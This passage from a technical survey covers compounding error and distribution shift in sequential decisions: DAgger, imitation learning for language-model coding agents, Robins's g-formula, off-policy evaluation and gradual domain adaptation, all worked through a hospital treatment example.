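5. Repeat the last three steps, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee has two parts. The first concerns any policy whose error rate is ε in the states that it visits itself. Compare 101 plans, where in plan k the policy chooses the first k doses and the doctor chooses the rest. Plans k − 1 and k are identical until day k, when the policy chooses the dose in one and the doctor in the other. If the two doses are the same, so is the expected cost. If they differ, let u be the most that one wrong dose can add to the total cost when the doctor takes over the next day. Going from plan 0 (all doctor) to plan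 100 (all policy) then adds at most

uTε

The second part shows that DAgger finds such a policy. DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far, which is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. The average loss of the successive policies, each measured on the states it produced, therefore comes close to the loss of the best single policy on all those states pooled. At least one of these policies must do as well as the average. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon if each round provides unlimited data.

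If the penalty is 1 for each dose that differs from the doctor's and 0 otherwise, u is at most 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is then 0.1, apart from a term that shrinks with more rounds of training. The bound for plain imitation was 10.

This improvement depends on how easily the doctor can correct a mistake, which u measures. If the doctor needs five days to bring a patient's blood sugar back to normal after a wrong dose, u is about 5 and the bound is 0.5. If a single wrong dose can cause permanent harm, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. DAgger teaches the policy how to recover from mistakes, so it helps little when even the doctor could not reverse the harm.

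The two bounds also define ε differently. For plain imitation, it is the error rate in the doctor's states, while for DAgger it is the error rate of a single policy over all the states visited during training, including strange ones. A simple policy may not do well in all of them. If its error rate on these pooled states were 0.02, the DAgger bound would be 2u. In this example, DAgger has the lower bound only if u times the pooled error rate is below 0.1.

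Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A linear controller trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about one lap of data per round, the controller never fell off. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained by plain imitation often got stuck against one. Controllers trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free because their training data came to include those situations.

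The gain was much smaller for reading handwritten words, where the only feedback was that each predicted letter became an input for predicting the next. Plain training identified 83.6% of characters correctly, and DAgger identified 85.5%. Ross and colleagues note that earlier predictions affected only a small part of the input.

### When plain imitation is enough

DAgger can be hard to use because the expert must judge situations that an imperfect learner has caused. In the insulin example, the hospital would have to let an imperfect policy treat patients. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) separates three regimes to determine when this kind of expert feedback is necessary.

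In the easy regime, the class contains the expert's policy. With enough data, the learner can reduce ε to zero, and plain imitation works.

In the hard regime, no policy in the class matches the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, so overlap fails. In the worst case, only an interactive expert can prevent error from growing quadratically with the horizon.

The Goldilocks regime, as Spencer and colleagues call it, lies between these. The policy class still doesn't contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state often enough that the density ratio between the learner's states and the expert's never exceeds some number C. The learner's error rate in its own states is then at most Cε by the weighting identity, and the extra cost of plain imitation is at most the smaller of uTCε and εT². With u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 0.5 instead of 10. If C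 is above 100, uTCε exceeds εT², so the limit on the density ratio no longer improves the bound.

In this regime, importance weighting can remove the factor C without asking the expert anything new. But the weights depend on which states the policy reaches, and so on the policy being trained. Spencer and colleagues solve this by training a separate policy for each step. The learner runs the first policy in a simulator to see which states it leads to on the second day, weights the expert's second-day records to match those states, trains a policy for that day, and continues. The extra cost is at most uT(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error rate and γ is the error in the estimated weights. A covariate shift method can therefore handle a sequence of actions if overlap holds and the simulator is accurate.

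Spencer and colleagues had trouble finding a benchmark that showed the benefit. With 25 expert demonstrations, plain imitation came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. On a simulated walking robot task, for example, it scored 5,349 on average and the expert scored 5,496. Spencer and colleagues conclude that such tasks belong to the easy regime and do not capture the failures that engineers see in practice. One such failure occurs when a self-driving car uses its previous action as an input. In the training data, a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a car that brakes by mistake may keep braking too.

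A different loss can also give a linear bound without an interactive expert. The log loss on a demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Suppose the hospital chooses among a million deterministic policies, one of which is the doctor's own. Minimising the log loss then selects a policy that matches her actions on every day of every demonstration. A policy that departs from hers at some point in a share p of cases matches all N independent demonstrations with probability only (1 − p)^N. With 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the selected policy departs from hers in at most 0.17% of cases. The extra cost in each such case is at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 0.17.

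This result is consistent with the quadratic bound. If the hospital knew only that the error rate on each day was at most 0.17%, the mistakes could fall in different cases on different days and affect up to 17% of cases in total, and the bound, εT², would be 17. Agreement over complete demonstrations rules out mistakes spread across cases in this way.

The linear bound assumes that the same policy applies every day. If the hospital chose a separate policy for each of the 100 days from a million candidates, there would be 10^600 possible combinations, and the bound would rise to about 14. Knowing how actions change the state can help in such cases. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that, with a deterministic expert, a learner with this knowledge can limit its extra loss to a multiple of T^(3/2)/N. For T = 100, T^(3/2)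 is 1,000, while T^2 is 10,000. With at least three states, no method can achieve a lower power of T in the worst case.

### Continuous actions

Counting mistakes makes sense when the policy chooses from a short list of actions and usually picks exactly the right one. But an insulin dose can take any value, so the policy will almost always be slightly wrong. The 0–1 loss counts each of these small errors as a mistake, so ε is close to 1 and the εT² bound is useless, and the analysis needs to consider whether the errors grow.

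Suppose each day's dosing error moves a patient's blood sugar by 0.001 units, and any existing deviation from the doctor's course grows by 10% a day. After 100 days the deviation is about 138 units. If existing deviations instead shrink by 10% a day, the deviation never exceeds 0.01 units.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in 2025 that the errors of plain imitation can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when disturbances die out by themselves and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. Their result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy based on the current state. It does not apply if the demonstrations are varied enough, and more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at once, can also avoid this error growth.

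This can happen because of how the policy responds to deviations. If the doctor's patients never deviate much, her records barely show how she would respond. A policy that fits those records well might respond to each deviation by increasing it by 20% of its size each day. Deviations that would otherwise shrink by 10% a day would then grow by 10% a day.

### What makes errors accumulate

A long sequence alone does not make errors accumulate. The table shows the expected number of bad days over the same 100 days if the policy has a 0.1% chance of a new mistake on each day it is still on the doctor's course.

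| Effect of a wrong dose | Expected bad days |
|---|---|
| One bad day, with no effect on later states | 0.1 |
| Five bad days, then full recovery | About 0.5 |
| No recovery | 4.9 |

Errors accumulate only if the learner's actions affect its later inputs and it does badly in the new states it reaches. It usually does badly because the training data contain few such states or because no policy in the class can handle them. The damage then depends on how long the learner takes to recover and, with continuous actions, on whether the policy's own responses enlarge small deviations.

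The hospital's repeated interventions can have all these features. They also change the score after each round, whereas the policy in these examples stays fixed while in use. The imitation results therefore describe how errors accumulate during one deployment. Retraining adds the feedback covered in the previous section.

### Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns. At each turn it may read a file, run a command or edit code. It uses the history of its earlier actions and their results to choose the next action, so an early mistake stays in its input.

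*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an agent's histories move away from those of the expert it imitates. Two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned from the successful runs of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each student attempted ten programming problems 50 times. The researchers used an embedding model to convert the history at each turn into a vector, then calculated the distance between the student and expert distributions. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Distances between random subsets of the expert's runs stayed very low.

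This fits the theory's account of growing covariate shift, but the distance does not measure mistakes, because a student that writes in a different style from the expert will also produce an increasingly different history, even if its actions are just as good.

Lauffer and colleagues then tried a remedy based on DAgger. The student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to turn 30, and finishes it. The student trains on the expert's part of the run only if the final code passes the tests and the run contains no long repetitive loops. They evaluated the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

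The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of the problems before further training and 36.0% after training on 3,000 additional complete expert runs. With a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs, it solved 39.0%, and with 2,000 complete runs in the mixture, it solved 40.0%. When the student also trained on its own actions from the corrected runs, it solved only 31.8%. Training on the states the student reaches seems to help mainly when the expert shows what to do there.

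The size of the advantage over plain imitation is uncertain. A published model of the same size, trained on about 5,000 complete expert runs, had a reported score of 40.2% but scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. In their comparison of takeover times, students solved 31.0% of problems after training with takeovers in turns 0 to 6 and 32.6% after training with takeovers in turns 16 to 30. The theory would predict a benefit from later takeovers, but this difference is eight problems and could easily be due to chance.

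Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, followed the original algorithm more closely. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or a stronger teacher acted, and the teacher supplied the action it would have taken in every state. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on software tasks in five rounds of 512 runs. The researchers compared this with four alternatives:

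- Plain imitation used 684 successful runs by the teacher.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the student for passing the tests.
- On-policy distillation let the student take every action and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for its words.
- Single takeover let the student act up to a random turn, after which the teacher finished the task.

The table gives the share of problems solved on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

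| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Plain imitation | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single takeover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how much the 4-billion-parameter student's choices differed from the teacher's in states that the student visited. With plain imitation, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger-style mixing, it stayed near 0.10. This measure is closer to a test of the mechanism than the share of problems solved, because it compares the two models in the states the student encounters in use.

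However, the results do not confirm DAgger's guarantee, which requires the expert's share of the actions during data collection to fall towards zero. Here the teacher's average share never fell below 60%. The chance that the student acted for ten turns in a row was at most about 1 in 10,000, so the student rarely trained on the results of a long series of its own decisions. Students trained with on-policy distillation, which does include these results, solved fewer problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to early runs in which a weak student fails before reaching any useful state. Coverage of the student's own states therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement.

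Neither study varied the horizon while keeping the error rate per turn constant, so neither tested whether accumulated error grows with T or T². Their results show that corrections in states the student helped produce can improve the student more than additional expert runs, at least for fairly small models on programming tasks.

A policy can fail on longer tasks for reasons other than accumulated errors. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-step table-processing tasks. At each step the model chose between two operations, and the system rejected wrong choices without changing the tables. The model completed all 20 test tasks with four steps, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen.

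To test whether earlier mistakes were responsible, the researchers placed the model in correct intermediate states of the sixteen-step tasks. From the fifth step on, it chose correctly only 50.4% of the time, about chance. The longer tasks put more tables in its input than its training inputs contained, which is covariate shift without any feedback from its own errors. When the researchers hid the contents of all tables not needed for the next step, which also gave the model a hint, its accuracy rose to 98.3% and it completed 18 of 20 tasks. A model of the same size, trained on sixteen-step tasks using only correct demonstrations, completed 17 of 20 with all tables visible.

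## Adding past actions and observations to the input

When doctors act on a risk score, P(Y|X) can change because their treatments affect the outcome but are missing from X. The hospital could add the treatments to X. If the input contains a patient's full history of treatments and observations, the outcome may depend on that history in the same way no matter which policy chose the treatments. A series of targeted, adaptive interventions would then be an ordinary covariate shift, in which only the distribution of histories changes. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the theory does not extend to such sequences, and it is correct for some of them.

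### Conditions for a stable relation

Suppose a patient's record contains an observation L₀, an action A₀, an observation L₁, an action A₁ and so on, and finally an outcome Y. The history h at each step is everything in the record before that step's action. Let b(a|h) be the probability that the hospital's old policy chose action a after history h, and let π(a|h) be the same probability for a new policy. The objection needs three conditions:

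- Sequential ignorability: given the recorded history, each action is independent of the outcomes that would follow each possible action.
- Overlap at every step: if the new policy can reach a history and then take some action, the old policy must have had some chance of taking that action after that history.
- Unchanged mechanisms: the processes that produce the observations and the outcome stay the same, and only the policy differs.

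A trial can guarantee the first two conditions by randomizing treatment at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the record and are never 0 or 1. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), which calls the first condition "sequential exchangeability", notes that such trials are rare in practice.

The record does not have to include every cause of the outcome. Suppose an unrecorded variable U, such as damage to the immune system, affects both the observations and the outcome. By Bayes's rule, the probability that U = u for a patient with a given history is proportional to

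P(u) P(l₀|u) b(a₀|l₀) P(l₁|l₀, a₀, u) b(a₁|l₀, a₀, l₁) …

If the policy uses only the record, its factors do not depend on u, so they cancel. Patients with the same history are therefore equally likely to have immune damage under the old policy and the new one, and P(Y|history) is the same under both.

The density ratio of a whole history simplifies too. The factors for the observations are the same in the numerator and the denominator, which leaves only the actions:

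w = π(a₀|h₀)/b(a₀|h₀) × π(a₁|h₁)/b(a₁|h₁) × …

A hospital that knows both policies can calculate the ratio exactly. In ordinary covariate shift, it would usually have to estimate the ratio from unlabelled data.

### Robins's g-formula

In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, Robins (1986) considered workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so those with the longest exposure can look misleadingly healthy. His g-formula uses records of people who received many different sequences of exposures or treatments to calculate the average outcome under a chosen sequence.

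Take two treatments with one observation L between them, and let Y(a₀, a₁) be the outcome a patient would have after treatments a₀ and a₁. The derivation has four steps:

1. By sequential ignorability, patients who received a₀ would have the same average outcome as everyone else. So E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = E[Y(a₀, a₁) | a₀].
2. Splitting these patients by what the hospital observed next gives Σ P(l|a₀) E[Y(a₀, a₁) | a₀, l], where the sum runs over the values of L.
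3. By sequential ignorability again, patients with the same a₀ and l who then received a₁ have the same average as those who did not. So E[Y(a₀, a₁) | a₀, l] = E[Y(a₀, a₁) | a₀, l, a₁]. Overlap guarantees that such patients exist.
4. These patients did receive a₀ and a₁, so Y(a₀, a₁) is simply their recorded outcome.

The result is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σ P(l|a₀) E[Y | a₀, l, a₁]

The formula for a longer sequence has one factor for each observation, conditional on the history before it. If actions under the new policy depend on past observations, the formula also has a factor π(a|h) for each action. *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data* (Gill and Robins, 2001) extended the theory to continuous treatments and observations.

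### A two-stage example

A hospital gives a first treatment to half of its patients at random. A symptom then appears in 60% of the patients who did not receive it and 20% of those who did. Doctors give a second treatment to 80% of the patients with the symptom and 20% of the others. Recovery depends only on the symptom and the second treatment:

| | Recovery without second treatment | Recovery with second treatment |
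|---|---|---|
| No symptom | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Symptom | 0.3 | 0.6 |

By the g-formula, the recovery rate would be 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.80 if every patient received both treatments, and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 if nobody received either. The two treatments together raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points.

Comparing patients by treatment alone gives a much smaller difference. Half of the patients who received both treatments have the symptom, because doctors mostly give the second treatment to patients who have it. Only 20% would have the symptom if everyone received both, so the recorded recovery rate among patients who received both is about 0.73 instead of 0.80. Among patients who received neither treatment, only 27% have the symptom, and their recovery rate is about 0.66 instead of 0.50.

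The usual adjustment for the symptom gives only half the true effect, because it omits the benefit of the first treatment, which works by preventing the symptom. Across the whole hospital, 40% of patients have the symptom. Weighting the recovery rates in the table by this share gives 0.75 for both treatments and 0.60 for neither, a difference of 0.15.

Importance weighting over histories gives the right answer. Out of 1,000 patients, 160 receive both treatments, 80 without the symptom and 80 with it. For a policy that always treats, the density ratio is (1/0.5) × (1/0.2) = 10 for those without the symptom and (1/0.5) × (1/0.8) = 2.5 for those with it. The weighted recovery rate is (80 × 10 × 0.85 + 80 × 2.5 × 0.6)/1,000 = 0.80.

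Ignoring the history can reverse the apparent effect. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, constructed a cohort of 15,000 imaginary people whose outcomes under every treatment sequence are known. Receiving both treatments lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 0.66 to 0.48. Comparing people by treatment alone gives risks of 0.39 without treatment and 0.51 with it, so the treatments look harmful. The usual adjustment gives 0.59 for both, so they appear to have no effect. The g-formula and weighting both recover the true risks.

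*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes a real study of the HIV drug zidovudine in which the count of CD4 immune cells had the same role as the symptom. The count predicted survival and later treatment, and earlier treatment affected it. Comparing only patients with the same count can mislead, because a patient whose count is low despite treatment probably has more immune damage than an untreated patient with the same count. *Causal Inference* gives a hypothetical trial in which treatment has no effect on anyone, but this comparison makes treatment appear to lower a health score by 8 points. The g-formula gives an average score of 60 with or without treatment, even though the trial did not record immune damage.

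### The cost of long histories

Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Its main difficulty is that the density ratios multiply over steps. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records in which it chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible action sequences, so only about 10 records match any given sequence. Each matching record gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get 0. With twenty steps, there would probably be no matching record.

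A policy that resembles the old one is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average squared weight is 1.04 for one step, 1.5 for ten and about 51 for a hundred. At a hundred steps, 10,000 records from the old policy still give roughly as much information as 200 from the new one. The difference between the policies at each step matters more here than the horizon.

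Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the variance of importance weighting by applying the doubly robust estimator at every step of a sequence, starting with the last. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task with 100 steps, their estimator was more accurate than importance weighting in all four comparisons when they divided the data suitably between fitting the pilot model and correcting its predictions.

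They also prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. Suppose the outcome arrives at the end and the analyst assumes nothing about which parts of the history matter. Let w_t be the product of the density ratios before step t, and V_t the expected outcome under the new policy once the observation at step t is known. The variance of any unbiased estimate from a single record is then at least

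Σ E[w_t² Var(V_t | earlier history)]

where the final outcome counts as the last observation. In the ten-step example, suppose a fixed sequence of actions leads to recovery with probability 0.8, whatever the hospital observes on the way. Only the last term is then above zero, and it equals 1,024 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 164. With 10,000 records, the standard error of an unbiased estimate cannot be below about 0.13, the same as from ten patients treated with that sequence. Perfect predictions would let Jiang and Li's estimator reach this limit but not beat it.

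An analyst can avoid large weights by fitting a model of each step and using it to simulate the new policy. This usually gives a less variable estimate, but the model's errors can compound over the simulated steps, much as the errors of an imitating policy do. Jiang and Li warn that this bias is hard to measure from the data. *Causal Inference* points out that 100 yes-or-no treatments have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so some modelling is unavoidable.

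### How Markov structure avoids the product

The lower bound treats every history as unique. Often, though, many histories lead to the same state, and only the state matters for what happens next (the Markov property). This makes off-policy evaluation possible over much longer horizons.

Suppose a patient's probability of having a symptom next month is 0.2 if they receive treatment this month and 0.6 otherwise, regardless of anything earlier. The old policy treats half the patients at random each month, so the symptom is present in 40% of months. If the hospital always treated, it would be present in 20%. Months with the symptom therefore get a density ratio of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and months without it get 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. To estimate the average monthly outcome under constant treatment, the hospital multiplies these ratios by an action ratio of 2 for treated months and 0 for untreated months.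 No weight exceeds 2.67, however many years the policy runs. Multiplying the action ratios across months instead would give a weight of 1,024 to a patient treated in all of the first ten months.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) developed this approach for policies that run indefinitely in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. The main difficulty is estimating how often the new policy would visit each state without having tried it. Their method uses the fact that each visit to a state follows a visit to a previous state. In the example, a quarter of the months with the symptom follow a treated month. Constant treatment doubles the weight of treated months and gives the others zero weight, so the density ratio for the symptom must be 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. In general, the ratio for each state also depends on the ratios for the states before it, so the method searches for a set of ratios that is consistent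 across all states.

They tested it on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a set of traffic lights. For the taxi, it was almost as accurate as running the new policy and averaging the results. Its accuracy also improved with longer records, while ordinary importance weighting got worse. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) later used the same kind of density ratio to learn a better policy from old records, in addition to evaluating one.

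This does not contradict the lower bound, because the Markov property is extra knowledge about the problem. If the property does not hold, the weights may be small and the estimate still wrong. For example, if the treatment stops working after twelve consecutive months, the state must include the number of consecutive months of treatment. Under the old policy, the chance that a patient's last twelve months were all treated is 1 in 4,096, but under constant treatment every patient eventually reaches that point. The weights become large again because the relevant history is long.

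### Causes that affect the choice of action

An unrecorded cause of the outcome is a problem only if doctors act on it. In the two-stage example, suppose half of the patients with the symptom are severely ill and nobody records which ones. Without the second treatment, the recovery rate is 0.5 for the mildly ill and 0.1 for the severely ill. With it, the rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The averages are 0.3 without the treatment and 0.6 with it, as in the table.

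Doctors can see who is severely ill, and they treat 90% of those patients and 70% of the mildly ill. They still treat 80% of patients with the symptom overall. But the untreated patients are now mostly mildly ill, and 40% of them recover instead of 30%. The g-formula gives a recovery rate of 0.56 for a policy that never treats, when the true rate is 0.50. More records from the same doctors would not correct this error, and no test on the records can show whether it is present.

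Evaluating an adaptive policy requires a more complete record than evaluating a fixed sequence of treatments. *Causal Inference* gives the example of an unrecorded scheduled clinic visit that affected both the first treatment and the measured cell count. The data can still be enough to evaluate a fixed sequence, but they are not enough to evaluate a rule that responds to the cell count, because the visit affects the measurement the rule uses.

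Some methods try to recover the missing information. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) estimates two "bridge functions", which link the recorded data to the new policy's results when the true state is hidden. The method is doubly robust in these functions, but such methods still need recorded variables that carry enough information about the hidden state.

The objection is strongest when software chooses the actions and records everything it used to choose them. Sequential ignorability then holds by design, even if the software targets the highest scores and changes its rule after every batch of patients. Sequential ignorability may fail again if doctors sometimes override the software because of something they noticed at the bedside.

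Software can cause a different problem, because a rule with no randomness has no overlap. If the software withdraws drug D from everyone with a score above 30%, the hospital gets no data on keeping such patients on D. Letting a random 5% stay on D at each decision restores overlap, but few patients will stay on it through several decisions. If the software makes this choice three times for each of 10,000 high-risk patients, only about one will stay on D throughout.

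### New actions and new combinations

Adding past actions and observations to the input cannot help with a drug that nobody has taken. If we add a column for the drug, overlap fails instead of the covariate shift assumption, as with the same-day clinic.

The effect of a new combination of actions can sometimes be predicted if each action appears in the records. Suppose no patient in the two-stage example had ever received both treatments. The g-formula would still give recovery rates of 0.50 for neither treatment, 0.70 for the first alone and 0.70 for the second alone. An analyst who assumed that the effects add up would predict 0.90 for both, although the true rate is 0.80. But if she knew that the first treatment affects recovery only through the symptom, she could combine the symptom rate from patients who had the first treatment with the recovery rates from patients who had the second,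 and get exactly 0.80. Knowledge of the mechanisms can replace records of the whole sequence, as long as the records cover each part of it.

### Interventions that replace a mechanism

The third condition fails if an intervention or an outside event changes how observations or outcomes arise. Suppose the infection that causes the symptom becomes resistant, so that 50% of patients now develop the symptom after the first treatment instead of 20%. The old records still give a recovery rate of 0.80 for a policy that always treats, but the true rate is now 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.73.

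In this case, the hospital can correct the estimate with ordinary covariate shift adaptation inside the sequence, without waiting to see who recovers. It measures how common the symptom has become and puts the new rate into the g-formula with the old recovery rates. In terms of weights, the factor for the symptom no longer cancels, so the density ratio gains a term that the hospital can estimate from unlabelled records.

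*Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives such a correction for a single decision when a policy moves to a new population. It multiplies a ratio that accounts for the different mix of patients by one that accounts for how doctors at the source chose treatments. The target data contain no treatments or outcomes. The method assumes that the outcome of each treatment depends on recorded patient characteristics in the same way in both populations, and the paper includes a separate sensitivity analysis for when this assumption fails.

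New inputs alone cannot reveal whether the recovery rates themselves have changed. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* that standard off-policy evaluation assumes that the policy changes and the environment does not. They instead calculate a policy's worst average outcome over a limited range of changes to chosen variables. In the two-stage example, if the symptom could become at most twice as common after the first treatment, always treating would still give a recovery rate of at least 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.75. This guarantee depends on the change staying within the assumed limit, which someone has to supply.

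### Retrained models as part of the history

A hospital that keeps retraining its score could also add the deployed model h to the input. The distribution map gives a fixed distribution for each model, so P(Y|X, h) is stable by definition. But overlap fails for each newly retrained model, because the records contain no outcomes from after its deployment.

The hospital may be able to replace the model with something simpler. If doctors respond only to a patient's own score, the score is the relevant action, and earlier models will have produced similar scores for similar patients. The hospital can then use its records from those models to predict the effect of a new one, provided that the earlier scores varied among patients who were otherwise alike. It can use treatments instead of scores if it records them and the score affects patients only through them.

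Retraining also makes the new policy depend on the old records. Jiang and Li note that their estimate is unbiased only if the records used for evaluation did not influence the policy. Even with complete histories and exact density ratios, evaluating the policy on the records used to train it can therefore overestimate its value, an error known as the winner's curse.

These methods also need many separate histories. Treating each patient's history as separate is reasonable if one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If patients compete for beds, or doctors change their habits after seeing how earlier patients did, the relevant history is that of the whole hospital, and there is only one, however many patients it treats. Ten similar hospitals that each made one yes-or-no decision a year for ten years would cover at most ten of the 1,024 possible sequences of decisions.

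## Guarantees stated for a whole sequence of shifts

Even if a hospital has only one history, several theories offer guarantees about that history. They differ in who chooses the shifts, what the learner observes after each one, and which quantity they bound.

### Adding up transfer bounds

The simplest approach is to apply a one-shot bound to every step. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that suits this purpose because it has no joint error term. Suppose that moving a patient's inputs by a distance s changes the model's prediction by at most Rs, and that changing the prediction or the outcome by s changes the loss by at most ρs. If a whole record, inputs and outcome together, moves by s, its loss then changes by at most ρ√(R² + 1) s. Averaging over the cheapest way to turn one population into the next gives

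|ε_(t+1)(h) − ε_t(h)| ≤ ρ√(R² + 1) W_t

where W_t is the earth mover's distance between the two populations. This distance includes outcomes, so the bound allows P(Y|X) to change.

For a fixed model, the increases in the error bound from successive steps add up. If each step adds 0.05, the bound for a model with a source error of 0.10 rises to 0.60 after ten steps and to 1 after eighteen. Even a model with no source error has no useful guarantee after twenty steps, because its bound has also reached 1.

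The guarantee holds no matter who chooses the shifts, and the hospital needs no feedback. But applying it requires knowing the size of each shift, including any change in outcomes, which unlabelled records do not show. The sum also counts shifts that cancel each other. If the population changes every winter and returns to normal every summer, the sum keeps growing even though the model's summer error stays the same. Comparing the first and last populations directly never gives a worse bound, because the distance between them is at most the sum of the distances between successive populations.

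### Adapting to gradual changes

A model that is updated as the population changes can do better. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a learner that has outcomes only from the source but gets unlabelled records from every population on the way to the target. The learner uses its current model to label the records from the next population, trains a new model on those labels, and repeats.

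Suppose a blood test reads 0 to 2 for patients who will not need admission and 6 to 8 for those who will, so the hospital uses a cut-off of 4. The analyser's readings then drift upwards by 1 each month. After five months the two groups read 5 to 7 and 11 to 13, so the old cut-off predicts admission for everybody. Labelling the new records with the old cut-off would not help, because every label would be "admission".

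With monthly records, the hospital can adjust the cut-off as the readings drift. After one month, the two groups' readings are 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. The old cut-off still labels everyone correctly, and the new one is 5, halfway between the groups. By the fifth month, the cut-off is 9 and the model has made no errors.

The covariate shift assumption fails here, since a reading of 6.5 meant admission at the start but not five months later. Overlap fails too, because no source patient had a reading above 8. Kumar and colleagues instead assume that some linear classifier separates the two groups well in every population, and that the share of patients in each group stays constant. They also assume that, within each group, no record has to move further in one step than the margin, which is the distance the model is trained to keep between its boundary and the data. In the example, the margin is 2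 and the records move by 1 at each step.

Errors in the first model can grow quickly. The bound of Kumar and colleagues multiplies the loss at each step by 2/(1 − s), where s is the shift as a fraction of the margin, and adds terms for the best achievable loss and for limited data. With s = 0.5 the factor is 4, so a loss of 1% could become 4%, 16% and then 64%, even without the added terms. Kumar and colleagues also construct sequences in which the loss actually grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

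He and colleagues prove a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. At a given confidence level, the error after T steps exceeds the source error by at most a constant times

TΔ + T/√n

plus smaller terms, where Δ is the average distance between successive populations and n is the number of unlabelled records from each. This is an improvement when the shifts are tiny and the first model is imperfect. But if every record moves by half the margin, the distance term is at least 0.5 per step (with ρ = 1), and the bound is vacuous after two steps. The bound of Kumar and colleagues stays at zero in that case if the groups separate perfectly and data are unlimited.

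The intermediate data also help in practice. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to classify portraits of high school students by gender, using photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, and gradual self-training through the intervening years raised it to 84%. In an experiment on handwritten digits rotated by 60 degrees, *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports the best results with an intermediate set rotated by about 30 degrees, and worse results without one.

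Interventions often skip the intermediate steps. If the hospital buys a new analyser that reads 5 higher, there is no month in which readings are only 1 higher. Moving a fifth of the patients to the new machine each month again raises the average reading by 1 a month, but it does not solve the problem. The readings of the patients who are moved still jump by 5 at once, and the old cut-off mislabels all those among them who will not need admission. Similarly, gradual self-training did not help when Kumar and colleagues shifted a population by gradually mixing in more target images.

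An intervention can also change outcomes without changing the inputs, as in the radiotherapy example. Self-training would then keep producing the old labels. The theory takes the sequence of populations as given, so it does not describe a hospital that chooses its next intervention because of an error in its latest model.

Even without interventions, real intermediate populations are often unavailable or ineffective, according to *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) therefore generate artificial ones. The method of He and colleagues also generates artificial populations, but it assumes that P(Y|features) is the same in every population for some set of features, which brings back the covariate shift assumption.

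*Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) assumes that outcomes arrive at every step. Even so, its bound on the final error contains a term, 3TρΔ, that grows with the length of the sequence. A hospital with plenty of recent outcomes might do better to train on the latest population alone, because it would then face only one step of shift.

Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Non-stationary Domain Generalization*, instead try to learn the pattern by which each population changes into the next, and use it to prepare models for future populations. They allow each change to depend on earlier changes, but not on the learner's models. An adaptive sequence of interventions has no pattern that is independent of those models.

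### Ordinary and dynamic regret

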